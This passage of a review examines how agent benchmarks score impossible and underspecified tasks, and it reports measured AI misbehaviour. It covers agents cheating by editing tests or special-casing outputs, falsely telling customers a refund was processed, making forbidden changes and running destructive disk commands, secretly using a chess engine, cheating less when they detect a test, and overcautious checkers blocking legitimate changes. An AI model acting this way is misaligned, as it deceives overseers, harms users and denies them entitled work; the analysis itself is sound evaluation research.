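Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any of these verdicts.

The judge reached the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it read them twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2%. In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the grader had failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the grader failed. One of these 929 ended politely, but the airline agent had cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

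The labelled sample contained 11 cases in which an agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. Im wondered whether it had missed the violations because the longer conversations had been shortened, but with the full text it still passed ten without the policy and all 11 with it. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but, like an agent that always declines, it objected to most conversations, including 40 of the 55 that people considered entirely correct.

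The benchmark's grader and the simple rule both caught all 11 forbidden changes. The rule caught them by definition, because Im counted a case as a forbidden change only if people thought the agent's decision was wrong and the agent had changed the database on a task that called for no change. The rule checks exactly that second condition. On a broader test, the rule did worse. People found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about whether, when or how to change the data. The rule caught 24 of them and the benchmark's grader caught 40. Most of the rule's misses were changes that the task called for but the agent got wrong.

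Judges can also overlook the opposite mistake, denying a customer a change they are entitled to. In some of Im's runs, a second model checked each change before the agent could make it. In one case it blocked a legitimate change to a retail order because the summary it received had cut off the line with the order's status. The benchmark's grader failed this conversation, but the judge passed it.

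None of this stops an agent from earning credit by doing nothing. Im's rule labels a run a "correct refusal" if the task called for no change and the agent made none, so an idle agent would get that label on every such task. A judge that reads the conversation could notice that the agent never said anything, but the judges in this study were too lenient or too strict to rely on.

The results have other limits. They cover only eleven forbidden changes, both agents used older models from one company, and the two people who labelled the conversations were Im and a colleague at the same organisation. The two also found it hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with the policy. Even after they discussed the criteria and tried again, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the final labels on this question 69%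 of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for the four methods.

### Asking for the right reason

Requiring a specific reason can make free credit harder to earn. The software company ServiceNow publishes a revised version of WebArena. *WebArena Verified* describes this version and the audit of all 812 tasks behind it. Instead of answering "N/A", an agent must report either success or one of five errors, which ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* lists: not found, permission denied, action not allowed, invalid data or unknown error. It must also state whether it was retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page. A program checks these fields for exact matches, without a language model, so an empty reply no longer passes.

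ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that this also discourages guessing. With *M* possible error codes, a guess should be right about one time in *M*. With five codes, an agent that declined every task would pass about seven of the 36 unachievable ones, lowering its overall score from 4.4% to 0.9%.

That figure is right for an agent that picks a code at random, but an agent could score higher by always giving the most common code. The most common of five codes must cover at least a fifth of the tasks, because the shares add up to 100%, so one in *M* is the least this strategy can score. If two-thirds of the unachievable tasks concerned missing information, an agent that always reported "not found" would pass two-thirds of them.

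The instruction also gives clues about the expected code. When a user asks for a shop's phone number, "not found" is a more likely problem than "permission denied", while "permission denied" may be more likely for a request to delete a project. "Unknown error" is an unlikely answer to a task designed to be impossible for a known reason. How much an agent could gain from these clues depends on how many tasks expect each code. ServiceNow's argument doesn't include these counts, but anyone can get them from the published dataset.

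Specific codes can also penalise agents that judged the task correctly. In two of ServiceNow's examples, the right code is "permission denied" when a user lacks the administrator role needed to delete a project, but "action not allowed" when a page is disabled for the user's role. These codes are easy to confuse, and an agent that swapped them would score zero even though it had correctly recognised that the task was impossible and knew why.

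No one has published a measurement of how much free credit the codes remove. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives on the agent it tested, but false negatives are the opposite error: correct runs that the grader failed. The figure also reflects the whole revision, including corrected answers and clearer instructions.

An explanation in the agent's own words might reveal more than a code. ServiceNow provides a field for one, but the grader ignores it. Scoring it would usually require a model judge, with the weaknesses that Zhu et al. and Im found. An agent could also write a vague explanation such as "the site does not provide this information" without looking, and it would fit most tasks about missing information.

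It would be safer to ask for something the agent could know only by looking. When designers make a task infeasible by removing a tool, as Cheng and colleagues do, a program could check whether the agent names the missing tool. A customer-service grader could check the tool calls to see whether the agent looked up the booking before refusing to change it. The do-nothing agent would fail that test, but an agent that looked up every booking and then refused every request would still pass.

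### A feasible twin for every impossible task

To catch an agent that refuses without judging the task, a benchmark needs cases in which refusing is wrong. The most informative ones closely resemble the cases in which refusing is right. For example, a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket can be paired with the same request for a refundable one. An agent that does nothing passes the first and fails the second, because the second requires a change to the database.

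Such twins are easy to write when the designer controls the data. WebArena builds its tasks from templates, and one task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. Replacing the number with one that belongs to no customer would create an impossible twin with otherwise identical wording. No phrase would mark the twin as impossible, so an agent would have to search the customer records to tell the two tasks apart.

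A benchmark that pairs each impossible task with a feasible twin can give credit only when an agent gets both right. Agents that always or never decline then score zero. If an agent declines each task at random with probability *d*, it gets the impossible twin right with probability *d* and attempts the feasible one with probability 1 − *d*. Its chance of passing the pair is at most *d*(1 − *d*), which never exceeds a quarter, and is lower if the agent sometimes fails the tasks it attempts.

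This rule is harsh on a weak agent that judges both tasks correctly but fails to complete the feasible one. To measure judgement alone, a benchmark could check only whether the agent declined the impossible task and attempted the feasible one, and report completion separately. But an agent could then pass by making a token attempt at the feasible task, so the completion rate would still matter.

OSWorld's infeasible tasks are harder to pair with feasible versions, because many ask for features that the program never had. A designer would have to add the missing feature to the program or base the feasible version on a similar feature that does exist. With a similar feature, an agent that knows the program's menus could tell from the wording which task is feasible.

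### Reporting both errors

Benchmarks without twins can still report results separately for feasible and infeasible tasks, since each task is already labeled. For WebArena, this would mean reporting that GPT-4 with the hint correctly declined 77.8% of the infeasible tasks and wrongly declined 54.9% of the feasible ones. It was therefore right not to decline on the other 45.1% of feasible tasks, which gives an average accuracy of 61% across the two groups. An agent that always declined, never declined or tossed a coin would average 50%. GPT-4's overall success rate of 11.70% does not show how close it was to that level.

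A benchmark needs a third figure, the share of feasible tasks completed, because an agent that attempts a feasible task may still fail it. With the hint, GPT-4 completed only 8.63% of the achievable tasks, though it attempted nearly half of them. If a benchmark counted false claims of infeasibility and failed attempts together, readers could not tell an agent that gives up too easily from one that is bad at using websites.

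Running trivial agents is another check that takes little compute. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report the score of an agent that does nothing, and they note that OSWorld had no published result of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested τ-bench with an empty run, which required no calls to a language model. If a benchmark has an action for giving up, the score of an agent that always gives up belongs in the same table. Subtracting that score from other agents' scores would be a mistake, because a good agent may have earned the same points by investigating each case.

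Separate rates also show how little evidence some benchmarks provide about performance on impossible tasks. GPT-4 gave 28 correct answers out of 36, so the 95% confidence interval for its recognition rate runs from about 62% to 88%. The uncertainty would be slightly larger on OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks, so two agents could differ by ten percentage points by chance alone.

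## How well do current agents recognise impossible tasks?

OSWorld and WebArena have too few impossible tasks to give more than a rough estimate of how well agents recognise them. Later studies have created larger sets of impossible tasks, or ones that test for specific weaknesses, often by altering tasks that agents could already complete.

### Taking away the tool

FeasiGen, which Cheng and colleagues released in May 2026, has 1,036 impossible tasks. They are adapted from four existing collections, which range from simple function calls (BFCL) to customer-service conversations (τ-bench) and give the agent a fixed list of tools. Three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, first attempted the original tasks. For each task the models completed, Cheng and colleagues removed the tools that all three had used. If every successful run used the payment tool, for example, the task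 probably can't be done without it.

Nine models then attempted the altered tasks. They were instructed to check first whether the available tools were sufficient. If a necessary tool was missing, they had to reply with the word STOP and name the missing tool, without using their own knowledge or improvising with unrelated tools. Because the instructions included a warning that a task might be impossible and a way to report it, this test is easier than one without a warning.

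The table shows how often each model carried on with an impossible task instead of stopping, averaged over the four collections. The last column compares how many tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) the model used on these tasks when it carried on and when it stopped.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Carried on with impossible tasks | Carried on, τ-bench only | Token cost of carrying on |
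|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% | 4.5× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 2.3× |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% | 2.7× |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 2.8× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% | 2.9× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% | 2.7× |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 86.0% | 3.6× |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 91.6% | 3.4× |
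| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% | 5.0× |

Even the best model, GPT-5.5, stopped on only 76.5% of the impossible tasks. The two models that stopped most often also completed the fewest original tasks, as one would expect if they gave up more readily. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often each model wrongly declared an original task impossible. But if GPT-5.5 had also stopped on 76.5% of the original tasks, it could have completed at most 23.5% of them. It completed 51.1%, so it must have distinguished many feasible tasks from impossible ones.

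The model did best on BFCL, where it stopped on 76.2% of the impossible tasks and completed 83.3% of the originals. On τ-bench it stopped on 64.5% of the impossible tasks but completed only 19.4% of the originals, so it may often have judged possible tasks to be impossible. Most of the other models hardly ever stopped on τ-bench. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is harder to notice there because the chains of tool calls are longer.

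Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably helped. Qwen3.5-27B did better than the 122B version, and the 405B version of Llama 3.1 carried on with impossible tasks more often than the 70B version. Turning on reasoning lowered the rate of carrying on by 14.6 percentage points for two Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest, which tended to suggest outside services the user could try rather than stop.

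GPT-5.5 also used more tokens when it carried on with an impossible task, averaging about 6,000 compared with 1,300 when it stopped. The tasks that a model fails to recognise as impossible may also be longer, which could explain part of the gap.

### Did the models complete impossible tasks?

Cheng and colleagues also report that models "correctly completed" hundreds of the impossible tasks, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. If so, the graders accepted bad work, the agents found other ways to complete the tasks, or the tasks were never impossible.

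A simpler explanation is that "completed" appears to include every run in which the model failed to stop. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.8% of the 445 BFCL tasks, or 106 tasks, and it is also listed as having "completed" 106. The two figures match for all nine models on all four collections. If "completed" meant that the model had succeeded, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have succeeded on 106 of 107 τ-bench tasks without the essential tools, after completing only 17% of the originals with them. There would also have been no failed runs from which to calculate how many tokens failed runs use.

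Some of the 223 may still be real completions. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of the supposed completions from their experiments and found that in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. The original tasks are public, so they suspect that models had memorised answers. But a capable model can also do a sum or define a word without a tool. In that case the task was impossible only because the instructions ruled out using the model's own knowledge, much as "using only built-in features" made some OSWorld tasks impossible. A user might be happy with a correct sum obtained this way, though not with a made-up booking number.

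Wrong labels explain at most a minority of the 223 tasks that GPT-5.5 carried on with. Two people checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could do the job. One task, for example, had lost its dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. If the same share of all 1,036 tasks were mislabelled, about 55 would be feasible. Even if GPT-5.5 had carried on with all 55, they would make up only a quarter of the 223. Lax grading could add a few cases, since τ-bench's grader passes some runs in which the agent does nothing.

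Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all three models had completed, but FeasiGen has 107 tasks from τ-bench, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on that suite corresponds to only 27. The runs used to find the essential tools may have had different instructions or a looser standard of success. If some of those runs had actually failed, the tools common to the runs would be weaker evidence of what a task needs. However, the human check doesn't depend on those runs, and it confirmed 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks sampled.

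### Splitting the work between two models

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which a planner worked out what the task required before an executor used any tools. The pairs carried on at an average rate of about 12%, compared with 49% for the nine models working alone. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the rate fell to 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor.

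The pairs attempted only impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 86% of impossible τ-bench tasks when it worked alone and with none when it planned for GPT-5.5. The drop could come from better judgement, since listing the necessary tools in advance would plausibly expose a gap, or from a planner that rejects almost anything. Cheng and colleagues give the pairs a combined score for feasible and impossible tasks, but they calculated it using the executor's solo success rate on the feasible ones. Until someone runs the pairs on the original tasks, the 2.6% can't be taken as a measure of how well they recognise impossible ones.

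### Invented buttons and impossible partitions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do when an obstacle is clearly visible. The researchers ran agents on existing benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and saved the agent's instructions, history and current screen contents at such moments. They then gave each saved moment to about a dozen models and asked for the next action. For example, if a user wants to fill in a field that clearly isn't on the page, the model should report that it is missing.

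A language model, o4-mini, graded each response. It gave 2 points for recognising the problem, 1 for an inconclusive response such as continuing to search, and 0 for acting on something that wasn't there. On impossible goals, the models with complete results scored 0 in 41% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 65% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. Some tried to click a button they had not seen, assuming it must exist. In other parts of the test, agents imagined a reply from a person who had not answered and acted on it.

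The average scores also show how rarely the models reported the problem. If an inconclusive response earns half the credit of a correct one, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the impossible goal in about 12% of cases and kept looking in about 47%. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest recognition rate, at about 21%. These estimates depend on a judge that agreed with people on about three-quarters of a sample. Zhang and colleagues also chose moments from runs in which agents had gone wrong, so the rates don't describe how agents perform in ordinary use.

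*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) presents BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks built on OSWorld, in which the agent can act for up to 15 steps and do real damage. The tasks are split equally among three kinds: instructions that become harmful in context, ambiguous instructions, and goals that are contradictory or infeasible. One infeasible task asks for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of the disk that a computer uses as extra memory. When the ordinary settings didn't work, agents turned to powerful disk commands, and some left the virtual machine unable to start.

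Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, blindly pursued the goal in 80.8% of tasks on average, according to a model judge that agreed with human labels 93.75% of the time. The rate was highest, at 87.4%, when goals were contradictory or infeasible. Agents fully carried out their intentions in only 28.9% of those tasks, but nearly half of the tasks cannot be completed at all, so the low figure is not evidence of caution. Claude Opus 4 blindly pursued these goals least often, in 70.0% of tasks, while GPT-5 did so in 96.6%.

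Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the overall average to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%. It is hard to say how much of the remaining blind behaviour is typical of agents in general, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked it, and no task is paired with a similar one on which going ahead would be right.

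### Tests that contradict the instructions

Programming offers a cleaner way to make a task impossible. A coding agent usually receives a description of what a program should do and a set of automatic tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests so that they contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by breaking its instructions, for instance by adding a line that makes the function wrong for 7 alone. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, and the ideal score is zero.

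Each task has two versions. One changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer to the same question. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed any altered test that either the official solution or the unchanged program could pass. This makes the labels better founded than OSWorld's, because a clever solution that passes a contradictory test is the behaviour the benchmark measures.

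GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected answer had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests, despite instructions to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others made a function count its calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true.

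The wording of the instructions made a large difference on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under looser instructions and 1% under the strict ones. The older OpenAI model o3 still cheated on 33% under the strict instructions. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the strict instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

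Agents cheated less when they could end the run than when they were only told to stop. In the main experiments, agents were told to stop if a test was faulty, but the setup kept returning the failed result and prompting them to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped relatively little, so the agents were not just flagging everything. Claude Opus 4.1 used the option much less. An agent's score on impossible tasks thus depends partly on whether the benchmark's designer gives it a practical way to stop.

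### "Your refund has been processed"

An agent that fails to recognise an obstacle can still report the result honestly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how often agents tell the customer that a task is done when it isn't. It uses 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. The failures were of every kind and mostly on tasks that could have been completed, so the study doesn't directly measure how well agents recognise impossible tasks.

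Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure, such as "unable to". Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones. Most conversations succeeded, so these false claims appeared in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

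In a third area, telecom support, the figure was 3%, or 15 of 442 failures. In telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check and change things, such as phone settings, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can. This may explain the low figure, because a customer who can see that the phone still has no signal is hard to convince that it's fixed. But telecom differs from the other two areas in many ways, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

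Another weakness of the labels is that they combine the wording of the last message with the benchmark's grade, so an agent that made a forbidden change and truthfully reported it could count as falsely claiming success. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, which suggests that such cases are a minority. In AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps such as email and music, Advani avoided relying on wording by using a status field in which agents record success or failure. Among failed runs with a recorded status, agents marked 75.8% as successes, though all the models were from 2024 or earlier generations.

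### One run, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks for a menu option that doesn't exist. The agent checks three menus and tells the user that the option is missing. Most people would call that good work, but the benchmarks would treat it differently.

OSWorld would give full marks to an agent that searched the menus for a missing option, as long as it ended by choosing FAIL. FeasiGen would also count this as a correct stop, since its rule considers only the final reply, and the search would only add tokens. In MIRAGE-Bench, the result would depend on the moment chosen for evaluation. If the screen already showed that the option was missing, opening another menu would get partial credit at best. BLIND-ACT's judge looks for signs that the agent set out to pursue the goal blindly. Shayegani and colleagues criticise agents that opened an image and selected the crop tool before noticing that the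 requested dimensions were negative, because the problem was clear from the start. An agent may need to look through the menus to discover that an option is missing, so a brief search might be acceptable.

ImpossibleBench's cheating rate would not distinguish this agent from one that gave up without saying anything, since neither faked a result. A 54% cheating rate therefore can't be compared directly with a 23.5% rate of carrying on. An agent might fail to notice that a task is impossible without ever cheating, or it might cheat because it noticed the contradiction immediately.

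### The models of late 2026

MIRAGE-Bench, BLIND-ACT and ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models break the rules on difficult or impossible tasks less often than their predecessors did in tests run by the models' developers, but those results can't be compared directly with the three benchmarks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time without an instruction not to cheat and 20.0% with one, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible desktop tasks, the rates were 13.3% and 3.8% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% and 31.6% for Opus 4.6, so the instruction appears to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more often there.

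OpenAI reports a larger change between two of its 2026 models. Given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Staying within bounds is only part of recognising an impossible task, because an agent could keep trying in vain without breaking any rule. OpenAI cautioned in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

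FeasiGen's 23.5% also comes from a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but these newer tests don't show what the figure would be today. Claude Sonnet 5 spent many steps on impossible subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, which suggests that at least one recent model still has the problem. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the latest benchmark in the WebArena line, doesn't test for it, because people confirmed that all 300 tasks were feasible. The best agents completed 62.3% of them.

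Models may also cheat less when they detect that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. It cheated in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On one task where Fable 5.2 cheated often, adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The benchmark line was a quick test on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. A model that behaves this way would cheat less on a recognisable benchmark than in ordinary use.

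Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to show its "ability to play chess" by beating one of the strongest chess programs, a hopeless task for a language model on its own. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played five games without the engine and lost. Hoang argues that the original wording could reasonably have included the tools at hand, although that doesn't explain why Astra never mentioned the engine in its final report.

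## How do benchmarks test whether an agent asks for missing information?

In Hoang's chess test, one question would have settled whether GPT-6 Astra could use an engine. To test whether agents ask such questions, benchmark designers usually take a task with complete instructions, remove a detail or make it vague, and keep the original version for comparison. Many also give the missing detail to a simulated user, who reveals it if the agent asks.

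### Removing a detail on purpose

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method by changing the instruction "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" to the vaguer "return the shirt I bought last week". The designers also make sure that the account contains several shirts from that week, because an agent that found only one would know which to return. The missing detail, that the user means the Nike shirt, goes into a short list of questions and answers that only the simulated user has.

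A good agent looks through the orders, notices the other shirts and asks which one the user means. The simulated user matches this to a question on its list and replies that it is the Nike shirt. If the agent asks about something that isn't on the list, the user tells it to find out or decide for itself. A program then compares the shop's database before and after the run. The agent passes if it returned the Nike shirt, changed nothing else and asked the question on the list.

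AppWorld-UL has 516 tasks of this type, set in nine simulated everyday apps. In 102, the instruction is underspecified. In another 102, part of the request is impossible, and the user offers an alternative when the agent reports the problem. A further 102 require the user's approval, and 210 combine these situations. Chen and colleagues made the alterations by hand, spending about six hours on each. They wrote a program that solves each task using the stored answers, which shows that an agent with those answers could pass.

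*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 real software problems from SWE-bench. GPT-4o condensed each problem report into a vague summary, and another copy of GPT-4o answered questions using the full report. Agents worked under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a chance to ask questions.

Testing an agent on the full version shows whether it could have done the job with all the information, so researchers can tell whether a low score came from poor questions or poor programming. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet regained up to 80% of its performance on the full reports, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

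The artificial gaps this method creates may not resemble real ones. GPT-4o's summaries contained fewer error messages, code snippets and steps for reproducing the fault than naturally vague reports did. But naturally vague reports have no complete version to compare with, so researchers can't use them to measure how much the missing details mattered.

### Five agents and one shirt

The table shows how five agents would score on the blurred request about the shirt under five rules. Full marks are 1, and the penalty for each question is arbitrarily set at 0.05.

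| What the agent does | Right result | Any question | Right question and result | Right result, minus charges | No wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the Nike shirt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks which shirt, then returns the Nike one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Asks ten questions, including that one, then returns the Nike one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Returns the wrong shirt, then asks which one the user meant | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
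| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most people would prefer the second agent, but none of the rules scores it above all the others. Two of the rules give full marks to an agent that few people would want, one that either asked a question too late or did nothing.

### Lucky guesses

In one AppWorld-UL task, the user wants the agent to attach a note about workouts to an email. There are two such notes, so an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time.

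To measure how often an agent could succeed by guessing, Chen and colleagues made the simulated user refuse to answer questions. GPT-5.5 still passed 24.5% of the underspecified tasks when graded on results alone. It passed 38.2% under the normal rules, which also require it to ask the right question. When it received the answers in advance, it passed 83.3%, so it could carry out most of these tasks once it knew what the user wanted.

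Testing several versions of a task helps show whether an agent passed by luck. The underspecified tasks come from 34 scenarios, each with three versions that differ in details such as a colour or size. When the user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 passed all three versions of only one scenario. Chance would produce about the same result, since an agent with a 24.5% chance of passing each version would pass all three about 1.5% of the time.

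Letting an agent submit several answers makes guessing more rewarding. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an agent plans trips for a simulated traveller and must ask questions to discover the traveller's preferences. The traveller reveals them only indirectly, for example by mentioning a packed schedule rather than asking for a direct flight. When agents could recommend several options for each flight, hotel or restaurant and were scored on the best one, GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.71 out of 1, after learning only 15% of the preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 learned 42% but scored 0.61.

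When each agent could recommend only one option, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.33 and Claude Sonnet 4's to 0.31. Claude again learned more of the traveller's preferences, 34% compared with GPT-4o's 27%. An agent can learn what the user wants and still choose badly, so the final score depends on its choices as well as its questions.

### Was it the right question?

The simplest way to reward asking is to count questions, but this also rewards agents that ask about everything. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full report or a vague summary and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. The table shows the results when the instructions stressed that asking was critical to success.

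| Model | Asked when the report was vague | Asked when the report was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% |

Llama would rank first on a benchmark with only vague tasks, even though it asked for information almost regardless of whether any was missing. The complete reports serve as controls, like the feasible twins of impossible tasks.

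The results also depend on how strongly the instructions encourage questions. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about only 56% of the vague reports when the instructions merely mentioned that it could ask if anything was unclear. With stronger encouragement, DeepSeek-V2's rate fell from 69% to 6%. The models almost never asked when the instructions didn't invite questions. AppWorld-UL tells agents to ask for help instead of making assumptions, so it measures how well they notice missing information when questions are encouraged.

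Even so, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and worked by writing code, passed only 48.6% of all AppWorld-UL tasks and 50.0% of the underspecified ones. The same type of agent with GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% overall. Opus asked the required question in 81.4% of the tasks with an impossible step but only 61.8% of the underspecified ones, compared with 80.4% and 51.0% for GPT-5.5. One likely reason is that an impossible step often produces an error, such as when an agent forwards an email to an address that doesn't exist, while a wrong guess in an underspecified task, such as attaching the wrong workout note, can go through without one.

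Chen and colleagues chose not to penalise extra questions, because tasks in these apps can have several valid solutions and the designers could not list every question a sensible agent might ask. This is fair to careful agents, but it also gives full credit to an agent that asks about everything. On the underspecified tasks, only 48% of Opus's questions were on the list, and the score doesn't show how many of the others were reasonable. But in successful runs, 80% to 91% of each model's questions were on the list, so these agents were not passing by asking about everything.

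The method also relies on the simulated user to match each question to the list correctly, although a manual check of 312 replies found only four bad ones.

A relevant question can still be a poor one if the answer adds little or the user is unlikely to know it. In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six questions when it had to ask, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated the information gained by measuring how much the answers changed a numerical representation of what the agent knew. Qwen scored 0.179 and Claude 0.171, so Qwen learned very little from its two extra questions. The Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem was unlikely to know.

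### Charging for questions

A score penalty for each question would discourage needless ones, since an agent would gain from asking only if it expected the answer to raise its score by more than the penalty. None of the suites in this section has such a penalty. UserBench comes closest, with a supplementary score that gives less credit for late recommendations. If an agent first recommends an acceptable option on turn *i*, the score for that option is multiplied by 1/(*i* + 1). Every turn counts toward *i*, including those the agent spends searching for flights.

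Claude Sonnet 4 found an acceptable option for 31.8% of the items it had to book, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for 18.6%. But Claude's first acceptable option came on turn 5 on average, and Qwen's on turn 2. The discount for later turns erased Claude's advantage, leaving scores of 0.038 for Claude and 0.039 for Qwen. Most travellers would probably send three more messages to get a much better chance of a suitable hotel.

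The right penalty for asking a question depends on how much the question bothers the user and how much harm a wrong guess would do. A penalty that makes sense when an agent is choosing a restaurant would be far too high when it is deleting a database. Qian and colleagues rarely saw agents ask too much in their tests, so a heavy penalty would mostly have discouraged agents that already asked too little.

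### Acting before asking

An agent may ask the right question only after it has made a harmful change. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tasks on a simulated smartphone, addresses this by checking every action that changes something. One of its 160 ambiguity tasks asks for a daily yoga session at 6 p.m. for six days and adds, "Ask me in case there are conflicts." The agent should complete the parts that are clear and then report the problem. The grader compares all the agent's changes and its message to the user with a reference list, and any additional change fails the run. An agent that books a session over an existing appointment therefore fails, even if it mentions the clash afterwards.

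GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed 69.2% of the tasks that only required carrying out a clear instruction, but 51.9% of the ambiguity tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in its "thinking" mode dropped from 62.1% to 27.3%. If the agent asks a question, nobody answers it. Froger and colleagues also required every ambiguity task to tell the agent to report such problems, because users differ in how often they want to be asked. The agent therefore has to notice the conflict, but doesn't have to decide whether to mention it.

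*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 tasks in which a wrong guess can do damage. The tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and include deleting old branches of code, undoing a release and silencing an alert. Each task has 32 wordings, all with the same computer environment and correct action. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how far the consequences of a mistake would spread. The clearest wording names one object exactly, while a vague one might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit.

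A program checks what the agent did in each run. In the next table, "safe" means the agent carried out the intended action and nothing else, and "overstepped" means it acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required. Each row lists a harness (the software that manages a model's context and tools) followed by the model.

| Harness and model | Safe | Overstepped | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
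| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

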